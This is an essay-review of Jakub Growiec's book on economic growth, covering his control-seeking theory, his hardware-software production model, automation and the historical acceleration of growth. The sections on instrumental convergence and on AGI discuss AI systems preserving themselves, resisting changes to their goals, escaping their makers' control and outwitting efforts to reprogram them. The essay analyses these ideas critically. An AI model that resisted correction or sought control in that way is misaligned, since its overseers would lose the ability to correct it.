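# Jakub Growiec's "Accelerating Economic Growth" (2022)

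## Where the book came from, and its claim that people seek control

In *Accelerating Economic Growth*, a short book, the Polish economist Jakub Growiec tries to explain how the human economy grew from bands of foragers to its present size, and where it may go next. Growiec is a professor at SGH Warsaw School of Economics and an adviser to Poland's central bank. Much of his earlier work concerned production functions, the equations that relate an economy's inputs to its output. Springer published the book in September 2022, in its series Frontiers in Economic History. It has 164 pages and eleven chapters, grouped into four parts: "The Drive for Development", "The Growth Mechanism", "The Great Leaps" and "Lessons for the Digital Era". The history covers five technological revolutions, which Growiec calls cognitive, agricultural, scientific, industrial and digital.

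Growiec aims to develop a new theory of growth that uses findings from physics, anthropology, psychology, history, philosophy and computer science. Most growth models assume that people want to consume more, but Growiec first asks what people want and draws on artificial intelligence research to answer.

### From working paper to book

The project took about four years. In 2018 Growiec circulated a working paper, *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth*, with a theory meant to cover all of human history. The paper's abstract already contains several of the book's ideas: each new era opens a dimension of development that was inactive before, growth speeds up from one era to the next, and production in the digital era combines hardware with software. But the paper has only three eras before the digital one (hunter-gatherer, agricultural and industrial), and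 the book's *Introduction* adds an "enlightenment era" between the agricultural and industrial eras. Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* may have prompted the addition. In a list of recommended books, Growiec praises Harari's attention to the scientific revolution of the 16th century, which he thinks probably mattered as much as the industrial one.

*The Hardware-Software Model* followed in 2019, and Growiec presented it at conferences in Warsaw, Manchester and Porto. It turned the two digital-era inputs into a general model of production that also covers pre-industrial economies. Neither abstract mentions a motive for growth. Growiec seems to have added that part of the theory, which opens the book, later.

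Growiec had a manuscript by the time of the COVID-19 pandemic. In an interview with Obserwator Finansowy, titled *The complexity of civilisation is a sign of development*, he said he was presenting its ideas in YouTube videos because they "cannot be quite conveyed through scientific articles" and might interest people outside universities. He also recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. He then thought it highly probable that no AI would surpass people in general ability within 20 to 40 years. He has since become far more alarmed, and now puts his p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, at 85%. In November 2021 he gave a public lecture called "300 Thousand Years of Economic Growth". Ten months later, the book's subtitle used 200,000 years instead. Both figures are common estimates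 of the age of *Homo sapiens*.

### Four goals and a threshold

In the book's second chapter, "Enter Local Control", Growiec (2022) asks which goals people mainly pursue in life. He bases his answer on the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same few intermediate goals.

The thesis began as a prediction about machines. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would show four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he also argued that almost all such systems would protect their own goals from modification. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its usual form. He wrote that some intermediate goals raise an agent's chances of success across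 a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists then, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it attaches no value to its own existence. Resources are also useful for many different goals. A person who wants to build a chapel and a person who wants to build a casino both need land.

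Growiec then extends the thesis from machines to living things, and people in particular. He argues that whatever else they want, they will pursue self-preservation, efficiency, creativity and resources. He calls the joint pursuit of all four *local control maximization* and considers it the force behind human development.

Growiec credits Bostrom with the thesis, but Growiec's four goals are the ones on Omohundro's 2007 list. Bostrom also includes goal-content integrity, which means that an agent will resist changes to its final goals because a future self with other goals would not work for the present ones. Growiec's later paper *Existential Risk from Transformative AI* (2024) treats this as part of self-preservation. Leaving it out is convenient for a theory about human beings, since people, as Bostrom remarks, often seem happy to let their values drift.

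If every species pursues the same goals, something else must explain why only humans built cities. Growiec argues that humans were the first species to cross the threshold of "net positive cumulative knowledge accumulation", meaning that they began to gain knowledge faster than they lost it.

A small change in how much knowledge is lost can determine whether the total grows or shrinks, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a band of foragers knows 100 useful techniques. In each generation ten of them die with the people who knew them, and the young discover eight, which leaves 98. If those rates persist, the stock halves in about 34 generations and keeps shrinking until all that remains is what a clever individual can work out alone. Now suppose that better language cuts the losses from ten to six, while people are no more inventive and still discover eight. The band then hands on 102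 techniques, and the stock doubles every 35 generations. In general, a generation that inherits K techniques, loses a share l of them and adds a share d passes on K(1 + d − l), so whether the stock grows depends only on whether d exceeds l.

In the 2024 paper, Growiec follows Harari in dating the crossing of the threshold to about 70,000 years ago. Before then, he writes, all new information was eventually lost unless it entered the species' genetic code. That is surely too strong, because stone tools grew more elaborate over hundreds of thousands of years before that date. Some knowledge must have survived and built up earlier, and the change may have been more gradual. The date also puts roughly two thirds of the 200,000 years in the book's subtitle before the event that supposedly started development.

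The threshold explains more than the motive does. Growiec more or less concedes this when he writes that what distinguishes humans is their ability to pursue the four goals. The motive instead explains why people who already have a global digital economy still want more.

### From evolution to AGI

In the third chapter, "The Force Unleashed", Growiec (2022) asks whether the rise of humankind was inevitable. He describes a sequence of filters that humanity has had to pass, each a point at which a civilization either moves on to faster development or fails. He gives most weight to the knowledge threshold.

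He then argues that human local control maximization began as a "sub-routine" of the evolution of species and later got out of evolution's hand, a claim the rest of the chapter depends on. The metaphor describes a difference in speed. Natural selection changes a species over many generations, through differences in survival and reproduction. It produced humans, who could learn, teach and plan, and once their knowledge began to compound, they could change their surroundings far faster than selection could change them. They could also follow their desires in ways that leave them with fewer descendants, for example by using contraception. In 2024, Growiec wrote that "we are ourselves a first instance of advanced intelligence with misaligned goals."

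The chapter then suggests that the same thing could happen again, with people in the place of evolution. Growiec speculates that the next filter may be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. This is partly because of the power that comes with intelligence and partly because of the orthogonality thesis, also taken from Bostrom, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and the choice of means. A system could be extremely skilled in this sense and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom claims that such combinations are possible in principle, not that they would all be equally easy to build. But the thesis implies that a sufficiently clever machine would not necessarily come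 to share human values just by being clever.

So in seeking control, people build AI systems that have goals of their own. Growiec names three features that could let the new process escape its makers' control: its speed, its ability to improve itself repeatedly, and its heavy demand for resources.

This argument from history has a single precedent, and Growiec concedes that the new case differs because people do alignment research (work on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), which had no counterpart in evolution. Developers can look ahead, test a system and withdraw it. Growiec answered in 2024 that correction works only up to a certain level of intelligence, beyond which a system could outwit anyone who tried to reprogram it. This answer assumes that the system would resist, which again rests on the thesis of instrumental convergence.

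### Idealized agents and real people

Bostrom wrote mainly about superintelligent agents because he thought a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would serve its goals. People are less consistent, and they tend to value survival for its own sake, so their wish to stay alive needs no instrumental explanation. Even when people share an intermediate goal, it need not be a driving force. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, to use Bostrom's example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

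The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow criticizes the logic of the instrumental convergence thesis in *Instrumental divergence* (2024). He separates the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue it. A billion dollars would help him reach his ends, he notes, but he won't try to get it because he values the time it would take more than the money. People who argue for instrumental convergence often show that resources are useful and then conclude that agents will seek them, without considering what the agents would have to give up.

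To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a perfectly rational agent named Sia, whose desires nobody knows. A function D gives every possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for states that satisfy her more. Gallow draws D at random from all such functions, gives Sia a choice between several acts, and supposes that she takes the one with the highest expected value of D. If she has n options and the probability that she picks a particular one is above 1/n, then rationality alone favours it. Gallow proves that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each act over the other. For example, reversing the sign of every number in D reverses Sia's preference.

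He does find that Sia is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping her present desires, and toward acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias toward survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

This is awkward for Growiec's list, because rationality as such does not support self-preservation, creativity or resource acquisition. Gallow upholds only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of desires, and it is the one missing from Growiec's four. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute even that item in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. The case for efficiency is stronger, but mainly because wasting what one could use is close to irrational by definition.

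Growiec could give the good reply that human desires aren't random, because natural selection shaped them. Bostrom makes this point about space aliens. He says an evolved creature would probably have motives related to food, injury and offspring, and a social one might also care about its reputation. Such creatures will have most of the four goals whether or not agents in general do. Sia's preference for keeping her options open also helps his case, because people usually use money and knowledge to do that, though Gallow warns that this preference is not the same as a preference for power.

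I think this reply saves chapter 2 at some expense to chapter 3.

If selection explains the four goals, then instrumental convergence explains little about people, and the human case is weaker evidence about AGI, which will not have evolved through a struggle for food and mates. To extend the argument to AGI, Growiec would have to show that training, or competition between developers, selects for the same goals in machines. In 2024 he mentions such an argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, but only in a footnote. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) concludes that the leading defences of the thesis do not establish a version strong enough to support fears of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. The warning about AGI needs that stronger version, although Chapter 2 needs only a weaker one, on which people tend to seek more control.

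Whole societies raise a separate difficulty. Their members want different things, so a society has no single final goal from which intermediate goals could follow, and one person's control often reduces another's. Selection again offers an answer, because groups that gather resources and knowledge tend to outlast or absorb groups that do not. The survivors may therefore look like maximizers even if few of their members are. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without seeking all of it or destroying every competitor, since it may give at least some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

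It is also hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory. A monk who gives up his property, a soldier who dies for his country and a well-paid worker who retires at fifty each seem to act against one of the four goals, but a determined defender could redescribe each as seeking some other kind of control. Gallow illustrates the problem with the word "power". If it means the ability to get what one wants at no cost, then power is useful to everyone, but so are birthday candles that cost nothing. Growiec runs a similar risk when he calls the known counterexamples trivial and says that they typically involve an algorithm that prefers to switch itself off at once. But in one of Gallow's counterexamples, an agent called Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and any time she spent gathering resources would delay the milk.

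The theory becomes testable if "control" has a measure chosen in advance, such as energy use, and "maximization" means taking every feasible chance to raise it. That version is probably false of individuals, because as wages rose in rich countries over the past century and a half, working hours fell, so people took part of their gains as leisure. The evidence better fits a looser claim that enough people seek more control often enough for knowledge and resources to grow once a society retains what it learns. A society that was safe from its rivals and could easily expand, but chose for centuries not to, would be evidence against even this looser claim.

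## How hardware and software produce growth

Since Robert Solow's work on growth in the 1950s, economists have mostly modelled output Y as a function of capital K and labour L, often written Y = F(K, AL), where A is the level of technology that makes each hour of labour more productive. In the book's fourth chapter, *Hardware and Software*, Growiec (2022) instead divides the inputs into hardware X and software S. He argues that people seek local control through planned actions, each of which needs something that moves and instructions for the movement. Hardware performs the action, software supplies the instructions, and output is F(X, S).

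People and machines can each do both jobs, which makes four inputs.

| | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware X (physical action) | physical labour, L | physical capital, K, including computers as machines |
| Software S (instructions) | cognitive work, H | digital software, Ψ, including AI |

A bricklayer belongs in both rows, since the job takes muscle and judgement. A robot also belongs in both.

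In the chapter, Growiec introduces hardware and software and argues that production requires both. He adds an argument about ideas and scale in the sixth chapter. The 2019 working paper *The Hardware-Software Model* already included the four inputs, and Growiec developed the mathematics in papers published between 2021 and 2024. In slides from May 2025, *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth*, he bases his case on four of those papers and lists the book as "the broader context".

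The fullest version of the equation is in a Brookings working paper with the same title as the chapter, where Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) write:

Y = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

N is the number of workers, each of whom supplies ζ units of physical labour and h units of skill. A fraction χ of physical capital consists of computers and other programmable machines, and ψ measures how good their programs are. Code costs almost nothing to copy, so Growiec assumes that digital software is copied onto all available computers.

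Technology, A, multiplies only software, because Growiec counts a stronger engine as more hardware and a better way of using it as better software. He also gives a physical reason, which is that thermodynamics limits how far energy efficiency can rise, while he sees no such limit on the number of useful ideas. Yet he treats energy, raw materials and data as free and unlimited, an odd simplification for a theory that starts from energy.

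### Mechanization and automation

Growiec uses *mechanization* to mean that machines replace people within hardware, and *automation* to mean that they replace people within software. The steam engine mechanized heavy work such as pumping, but people still decided what to pump and when. The Jacquard loom of 1804 was an early case of automation because punched cards, rather than a person at the loom, determined the pattern in the cloth. Large-scale automation became possible only with the digital computer.

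Industrial machines replaced muscles and made thinking more valuable, because somebody had to direct the new equipment. That history doesn't show what happens to wages when machines replace thinking as well. Growiec and colleagues therefore call it "false comfort" to argue that new occupations may replace those lost to AI, as they did with industrial machines.

### Why one scarce input can hold back growth

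Hardware and software are complements. An excavator can't dig a useful trench without something to steer it, and even a perfect plan for a trench can't move earth by itself. Within hardware and within software, though, people and machines can replace each other. A person with a spade can dig the same trench as an engine, and a clerk can add up the same sum as a spreadsheet.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and not an estimate, shows what complementarity does:

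Y = 1/(0.5/X + 0.5/S)

With X = S = 100, output is 100. If hardware rises tenfold and software stays the same, output rises only to about 182. Output stays below 200 however much hardware grows, because the term 0.5/S remains. If both rise tenfold, output reaches 1,000.

This ceiling depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. There is a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1, and in the illustration it is 0.5. Under another common formula, Y = √(XS), the elasticity is exactly 1. Output is still zero if either input is missing, but a tenfold rise in hardware takes output to 316, and there is no ceiling. Growiec's physical argument shows that production needs both inputs, but the claim that the elasticity is below 1 needs separate evidence.

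### Partial and full automation

Software can have a bottleneck of its own. In *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021, in print 2022), Growiec models a task that requires two steps. Machines can do only one of them under partial automation and both under full automation.

The illustration can show the consequences of partial and full automation if machines do all the physical work and each input earns what its last unit adds to output. Under partial automation, human thinking (H) and digital software (Ψ) combine by the same formula as before, S = 1/(0.5/H + 0.5/Ψ), and both start at 100. Under full automation, they add up, S = H + Ψ, and both start at 50. In both cases output begins at 100, of which people receive 25. Hardware then grows to 1,000, and digital software grows to 1,000 in the partial case and 950 in the full one, while human thinking stays the same.

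| | Output | Wage (start = 1) | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, both cases | 100 | 1 | 25% |
| After growth, partial automation | 308 | 9.5 | 77% |
| After growth, full automation | 1,000 | 1 | 2.5% |

Under partial automation, human thinking becomes the scarce input. Wages rise sharply, but output cannot exceed 400, no matter how many machines there are. Full automation removes this limit, but workers gain nothing from the extra output.

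Growiec proves the same pattern in general form. With partial automation, and without population growth or better technology for the human step, output and wages approach a ceiling and labour's share of income approaches 100%. With full automation, labour's share approaches zero, and wages stay constant if machines are perfect substitutes for people or rise more slowly than output if they are not. If people can choose how much to work, they work less and less under full automation, which Growiec calls technological unemployment. He admits that it could come earlier, under partial automation, if some people cannot learn the steps that remain.

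In the model, labour's share first falls on both paths, as machines displace people from the easier step, and then rises as people concentrate on the harder one. The paths diverge only when machines become productive enough to take over the harder step too. Until then, it is hard to tell which path an economy is on, and a rising labour share would not prove that full automation is impossible.

Growiec's business examples are less convincing than his mathematics. He contrasts Kodak, which employed about 145,000 people at its peak, with Instagram, which a team of fifteen founded in 2010. He also says that Amazon puts a book in a customer's hand "without any human input", but Amazon had roughly 800,000 employees at the end of 2019, many of them in warehouses. It had automated the shop assistant's work and hired many people to do the rest, which is closer to his account of partial automation.

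In *What will drive global economic growth in the digital age?*, Growiec (2023) extends the analysis to long-run growth. He argues that research has been the main engine of growth since the industrial era began. If machines could do every essential task in either production or research, the accumulation of programmable machines would become the main engine instead. More computers would produce more output, part of which would pay for still more computers, and the need for human input would not slow the process.

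In *Industry 4.0?* (2023), Growiec works out what happens to growth if some tasks always need people. The result depends on φ, which measures how much existing knowledge helps research. If φ is 1, knowledge raises the productivity of software in research exactly as it does in production. If φ is 1 or above, growth continues at a steady rate, driven by new ideas and by the machines that researchers use. If φ is below 1, growth gradually slows, although output keeps rising. If knowledge also decays, growth eventually stops, much as it did for foragers who forgot techniques as fast as they found them. Growiec does not expect growth to stop this way, because he thinks the rate of decay has been close to zero since printed books became common.

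### Ideas that everyone can use at once

So far, output has at best kept pace with the inputs. In the book's sixth chapter, *Scale of Operations*, Growiec (2022) uses an argument from the American economist Paul Romer to explain why output can grow faster than they do. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Two farmers cannot use the same plough at the same time, but every farmer can use its design. A larger economy therefore needs more ploughs but can keep using the same design.

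As a result, production has increasing returns to scale: when all inputs grow by the same proportion, output grows by a larger one. In the illustration, S is the amount of thinking multiplied by the level of knowledge, A. Doubling hardware and thinking doubles output from 100 to 200. Doubling knowledge as well raises it to 267.

Growiec argues that the scale of human activity grew after each software revolution (cognitive, scientific and digital), which eventually led to a global research network and a global economy. The link makes sense because those revolutions changed how people discover, store and share ideas. Many people can use the same idea at once, whereas a tonne of coal that one factory burns is gone for every other factory. Hardware revolutions can also increase the returns to ideas. Farming, for example, fed far more people, and Romer's argument implies that a larger population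 will have more inventors and more users for each invention.

The book also describes development as a "great pendulum" that swings between hardware and software. When one is scarce, people have most to gain from a breakthrough that supplies it. In the industrial era, for example, the abundance of machines created a demand for education and later for computers. Full automation would swing the pendulum back, since computing power and energy would become the scarce inputs. The pendulum describes when a revolution would be useful, but not why one occurs. Growiec and colleagues concede in 2024 that their framework does not explain what causes technological revolutions.

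### A test on American data

The 2024 paper is also the first attempt to measure hardware and software, using data for the United States from 1968 to 2019. Official statistics don't divide a nurse's working day into physical and mental work, so the authors had to construct all four series.

For labour, they used a government database that rates the importance of various activities in almost 1,000 occupations. They calculated a manual share for each occupation, counted the rest as cognitive, and applied the shares to survey data on hours worked. For capital, they counted all investment in buildings as hardware and all investment in intellectual property as software. They split 25 categories of equipment between the two according to who uses them, assuming that people in more cognitive jobs use equipment with more software. They then added up past investment and subtracted depreciation. They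 assumed that technology improved by 1.5% a year.

On these measures, software grew by 3.5% a year and hardware by 1.8%. Over the period, the machine share of hardware rose by about 60% and the machine share of software by about 88%. Automation clearly accelerated after the early 2000s.

The next step was growth accounting, which multiplies each input's growth rate by its share of income to find how much it added to GDP growth. GDP grew by an average of 2.71% a year. The second column of results below comes from a robustness check that used West German data to let the content of each job change over time.

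| Contribution to annual GDP growth (percentage points) | Main estimate | Changing job content |
|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive work | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Digital software | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Physical capital | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Human physical labour | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Unexplained | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The authors conclude that human capital contributed most and digital software second most, but this ranking is uncertain because the order reverses in the check. The very small unexplained part isn't evidence for the theory, because the authors chose the parameters partly to match average GDP growth.

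A little more than half of human capital's 1.13-point contribution comes from an assumption about technology. This input grew by 2.8% a year, but the published shares imply that hours of cognitive work grew by only about 1.3%. The remaining 1.5 points are the assumed improvement in technology.

The measurement also doesn't match the theory. The theory excludes all skill and know-how from physical labour, but the activities that the authors count as manual include operating vehicles, manual dexterity and spatial orientation, all of which depend heavily on the brain.

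The study does not estimate how easily one input can replace another. No earlier estimates were available for hardware and software, so the study uses elasticities of substitution chosen to roughly reproduce GDP growth, labour's share of income and the higher pay for cognitive work. It sets the elasticity at 0.83 between hardware and software and 0.36 between human and digital thinking, and it treats people and machines as perfect substitutes in physical work. The robustness checks change how the inputs are measured and then refit the elasticities in the same way.

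These choices have little effect on the accounting. If every elasticity is set to 1 and the weights stay the same, the four contributions are about 1.11, 0.78, 0.68 and 0.16 points, almost identical to the main estimate. This makes the accounting more robust, but it also means the results provide little evidence on whether hardware and software are complements.

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between hardware and software, and the authors' other parameters, a tenfold rise in hardware alone would multiply output by about 2.4. Output would still have a ceiling, but it would be about 18 times the starting level, compared with twice in the simple illustration. With an elasticity of 0.36 between human cognitive work and digital software, even unlimited digital software could raise total software by only about 22% if human cognitive work stayed at its average for the period. Full automation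 requires this second elasticity to rise above 1, and the authors' baseline forecast assumes that it will. They base this assumption on arguments about AI and surveys of experts, because their data cover a time when machines could do only some cognitive tasks.

### Comparison with models of tasks

The best-known alternative comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who model production as many tasks, each done by a person or a machine. In Growiec's summary of their models, automation displaces people from some tasks but also makes the economy more productive, which raises demand for people in the remaining tasks. New tasks can then increase the role of labour again if machines can't yet do them.

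These models are better for studying particular occupations, because they show which workers lose a task and where they might go next. They also explain how new kinds of work appear, which Growiec leaves out and lists as a limitation of his 2021 paper. The two approaches are compatible, since Growiec and colleagues describe their equation as a condensed version of a model with many tasks.

Growiec's framework is better suited to questions about very long periods. It applies to economies without machines, and it distinguishes replacing diggers, which raised the demand for human thinking, from replacing clerks, which lowered it. It also covers a case that he says Acemoglu and Restrepo exclude by assumption, in which machines can do every existing and new task, so new tasks would not help workers.

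Growiec may underestimate how hard physical work is to automate. In *Industry 4.0?* he calls it uncontroversial that machines could eventually do all of it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that many simple physical tasks are harder for robots than abstract reasoning is for computers, and it assigns the two kinds of task different automation costs. In its numerical example, machines take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years, but labour still receives around half of all income because people remain necessary for physical tasks. Labour's share falls to zero only by year 100.

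Growiec could reply that robots lack the skill to control their hands, and that his theory counts this skill as software, so automation in this example is still only partial. This reply is consistent with his definitions, but full automation would then require much more than an AI that can do all office work. Workers could keep a large part of total income for decades after such an AI arrived.

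## Five technological revolutions and the evidence that growth sped up

Growiec (2022) describes economic history as alternating between hardware and software. In chapter 7, *Accelerating Growth in the Past*, he classes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as revolutions in energy, and the cognitive, scientific and digital ones as revolutions in learning. Each opened a new dimension of development, a quantity that then began to grow fast.

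| Revolution | Rough date | What it expanded | Dimension it opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 70,000 years ago | Learning (software) | Information about ecosystems |
| Agricultural | 10,000 years ago | Energy (hardware) | Population |
| Scientific | 16th century | Learning (software) | Scientific knowledge |
| Industrial | 1800 | Energy (hardware) | GDP |
| Digital | 1980 | Learning (software) | Useful data |

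The last column pairs the dimensions with the revolutions in the order the chapter's abstract lists them. The abstract's list starts with a sixth dimension, "habitat capacity", which probably belongs to the time before people could accumulate knowledge. The date for farming comes from a Cold Takes blog post, *A note on historical economic growth*, and the other dates come from Growiec's papers and interviews.

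In the cognitive revolution, humans crossed the knowledge threshold, and foragers could then accumulate knowledge about plants, animals and seasons. Farmers captured more of the sun's energy on each hectare, so the same land fed many more people. The scientific revolution gave people methods for producing and checking knowledge. Steam engines then converted the energy in coal into mechanical work, and computers began to store and process some of the information that only brains had handled before.

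Growiec counts the digital revolution separately from the industrial one because industrial machines extended people's capacity for physical action, while digital machines extend their capacity to process information. Robert Gordon and Klaus Schwab, whom he cites in *Industry 4.0?*, instead treat computers as a third wave of the industrial revolution, after steam (1770–1840) and electricity (1870–1920). By Growiec's reasoning, AI is part of the digital revolution. Growiec and colleagues compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which were a second wave of breakthroughs within an era that had already begun.

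### From four eras to five revolutions

The book adds the scientific revolution to the four eras of Growiec's first version, the 2018 paper *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth*. The image of a pendulum depends on this addition, because the original four eras run software, hardware, hardware, software. With the scientific revolution between the two hardware eras, revolutions in learning (software) and energy (hardware) alternate throughout.

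Other authors count technological revolutions differently. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) recognizes only two "production revolutions", the agricultural and the industrial, and considers the industrial one unmatched in the breadth of its effects. It also describes a scheme by Robert Ayres with five technological transformations, all since 1770. Growiec's five revolutions span 70,000 years. The count depends on how large a change has to be to qualify as a revolution.

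### How fast each era grew

Growiec measures development throughout history by aggregate human control, meaning people's total power over their surroundings. Within that frame, he uses a different measure for each era. He explained why in an interview with Obserwator Finansowy. Before industry, civilization grew mainly by adding people, and the useful measure of productivity was yield per hectare. National accounts came later, to measure an industrial economy. He expects a growing share of value to fall outside GDP, just as GDP once diverged from farm output.

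Growiec and colleagues credit the book with two sets of doubling times. Data volume, processing power and bandwidth double every two to three years, and world GDP doubles every 20 to 30. A quantity that doubles every T years grows at an annual rate of 2^(1/T) − 1, which makes the two directly comparable:

| | Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Data, processing power, bandwidth | 2–3 years | 26–41% |
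| World GDP | 20–30 years | 2.3–3.5% |

*Accelerating Growth in the Future*, Growiec (2022), the book's eighth chapter, describes the gap as one order of magnitude, or a factor of about ten. Slides from a talk in Warsaw, *Global Growth Perspectives in a World of Digital Innovation and AI*, Growiec (2023), give similar figures of 20–30% a year for programmable hardware and 2–3% for the technical progress that makes labour more productive.

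Growiec claims that growth accelerated by orders of magnitude after *each* revolution, but this comparison is between two different quantities in the same years. World GDP did not start doubling every three years in 1980. Digital data also started from almost nothing. Less than 1% of the world's information was digital in the mid-1980s, against more than 99% now, according to a 2016 study that Growiec and colleagues quote. Most things that begin near zero and catch on grow very fast for a while. British railway track grew far faster than British output in the 1840s, but its mileage doesn't measure how fast the economy was growing.

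Growiec has a better defence than this comparison suggests. He told Obserwator Finansowy that the world's total computing power used to be proportional to its population, since everyone had one brain and there was no other effective way to compute. On this view, the choice of population and data isn't arbitrary, because both track the capacity to process information. But a consistent total would have to include brains after 1980 as well as before. Computers were a tiny part of such a total at first, so it would have risen gradually as computers caught up with brains, rather than jumping at the start of the digital era.

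### One yardstick from beginning to end

World population provides a simple check on whether growth sped up. The figures below are round numbers within the usual range of estimates, and the earliest is little better than a guess.

| Period | World population | Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to year 1 | 5 million to 200 million | 1,900 years | 0.04% |
| Year 1 to 1800 | 200 million to 1 billion | 775 years | 0.09% |
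| 1800 to 2022 | 1 billion to 8 billion | 74 years | 0.9% |

Growth roughly doubled between the first period and the second, then rose tenfold, then fell in the digital era. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%.

World product shows a similar acceleration, with larger numbers. Since the early 19th century, income per person has risen about 14-fold, according to Devpolicy's *Explaining growth from the dawn of humanity* (2022), and population about sevenfold. Total output therefore rose about a hundredfold, or roughly 2.3% a year. Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence and output could not grow much faster than population, so 0.1% a year is a fair guess for the earlier rate. Growth thus sped up more than tenfold in the industrial era by either measure, and switching from population to GDP at that point does little to inflate the acceleration.

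For the longer run, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses estimates of world product by the economic historian Brad DeLong. Growth rates in this series span five orders of magnitude. Each time the economy doubled, the amount it added per year rose by a factor of about 2.8 to 3.4 (2^1.5 to 2^1.75), compared with 2 under steady exponential growth. But growth fell well behind this accelerating trend in the 20th century, and it has slowed over the last 50 years.

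The industrial revolution passes the test easily. The agricultural revolution probably passes, but only because foragers' growth was so slow, and the evidence for that is the weakest part of the record. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) still leaves open whether farming raised population growth at all. The digital revolution fails on both population and world product, and the order of magnitude Growiec credits to it comes entirely from the change of measure. A unit for aggregate human control would settle whether that change is legitimate.

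Growiec cautions that technologies from different eras coexist and affect one another. Tractors mechanized farming, and computers now run factories. This overlap also makes the timing of revolutions less clear. If farming makes up 95% of an economy and grows by 0.1% a year, while industry makes up 5% and grows by 3%, total growth rises from about 0.25% to 1.5% over a century, although neither sector speeds up. A sudden invention can thus produce a gradual rise in total growth, which makes revolutions hard to identify from totals alone.

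### Steady acceleration or separate jumps

The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that growth had accelerated in a regular way since prehistory. More people have more ideas, and better ideas let the land support more people. A general form of the relation is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is the size of the population or the economy and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential, with a constant rate. If B is 1, as Kremer found for population, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles. This is hyperbolic growth. For any B above 0, y becomes infinite at a finite date, 1/(B × g) years after a moment at which the growth rate is g. With B = 1 and growth of 1% a year, that takes 100 years.

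In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, doubted Kremer's claim. Much of the early population data is guesswork. Garfinkel also thought the test should leave out the industrial era, since every theory accepts that growth rose then. When he fitted the equation to population before 1700, his confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so he could not rule out plain exponential growth. He found it more natural to think that growth changed phase around the industrial revolution, because farming societies lacked fossil fuels, mass education and organized research.

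David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied that Garfinkel should have focused on whether B exceeds 0. Roodman's own estimate of B for world product since 10,000 BCE was about 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. He also objected that Garfinkel had no explicit model of random shocks. Without one, any curve "fits" the data, because the error term absorbs whatever the curve misses.

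The two estimates don't conflict as much as they seem to, since Roodman's covers the industrial era and Garfinkel's stops before it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who joined the exchange, offered a rougher test of the disputed period. If output grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have meant growth of about 13,000-fold. That is implausible (the population table above shows a 40-fold rise), so growth must have sped up sometime between the arrival of farming and steam power. Garfinkel answered that a single period of fast growth might be noise.

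Roodman fitted his model to data up to 1700 and found that it assigned a probability of only about 10% to world product as high as it was in 1820. He accepted that separate episodes may describe the past better. Garfinkel concluded that the two views were comparably plausible. Drozd-Rzoska (2025) found that the growth rate of world population has both risen and fallen, and that the industrial era is unique, which is closer to the episodic view.

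Growiec's account requires growth to have sped up in distinct episodes, because under Kremer's equation the five revolutions would only be names for stretches of one curve. Yet the first chart in his 2023 slides draws on Roodman's extrapolation, which includes no distinct revolutions. The period between 1500 and 1800 is especially awkward for his account. Growth rose then, as one would expect from a scientific revolution, but Garfinkel points out that potatoes and maize had just arrived from the Americas and may explain much of the surge in population.

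### Galor's rival account

Oded Galor, an economist at Brown University, explains both the long stagnation and the escape from it with one mechanism, in what he calls unified growth theory. Devpolicy summarizes the theory in a review of his book *The Journey of Humanity*. Galor starts from Thomas Malthus's claim that any rise in income leads to more births, until income per person is back at subsistence. Meanwhile, the growing population slowly speeds up invention by supplying more inventors and more demand for inventions. Past a certain threshold, technology changes so fast that education becomes worthwhile, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each one. Population growth then stops absorbing the gains, and incomes start to grow quickly.

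This explains several things that Growiec's scheme includes but does not explain. It accounts for the fall in population growth as countries grew rich, which ended the feedback loop in Kremer's equation. It also fits the effects of the Black Death, which killed so many English workers that wages rose. Wages fell again as the population recovered.

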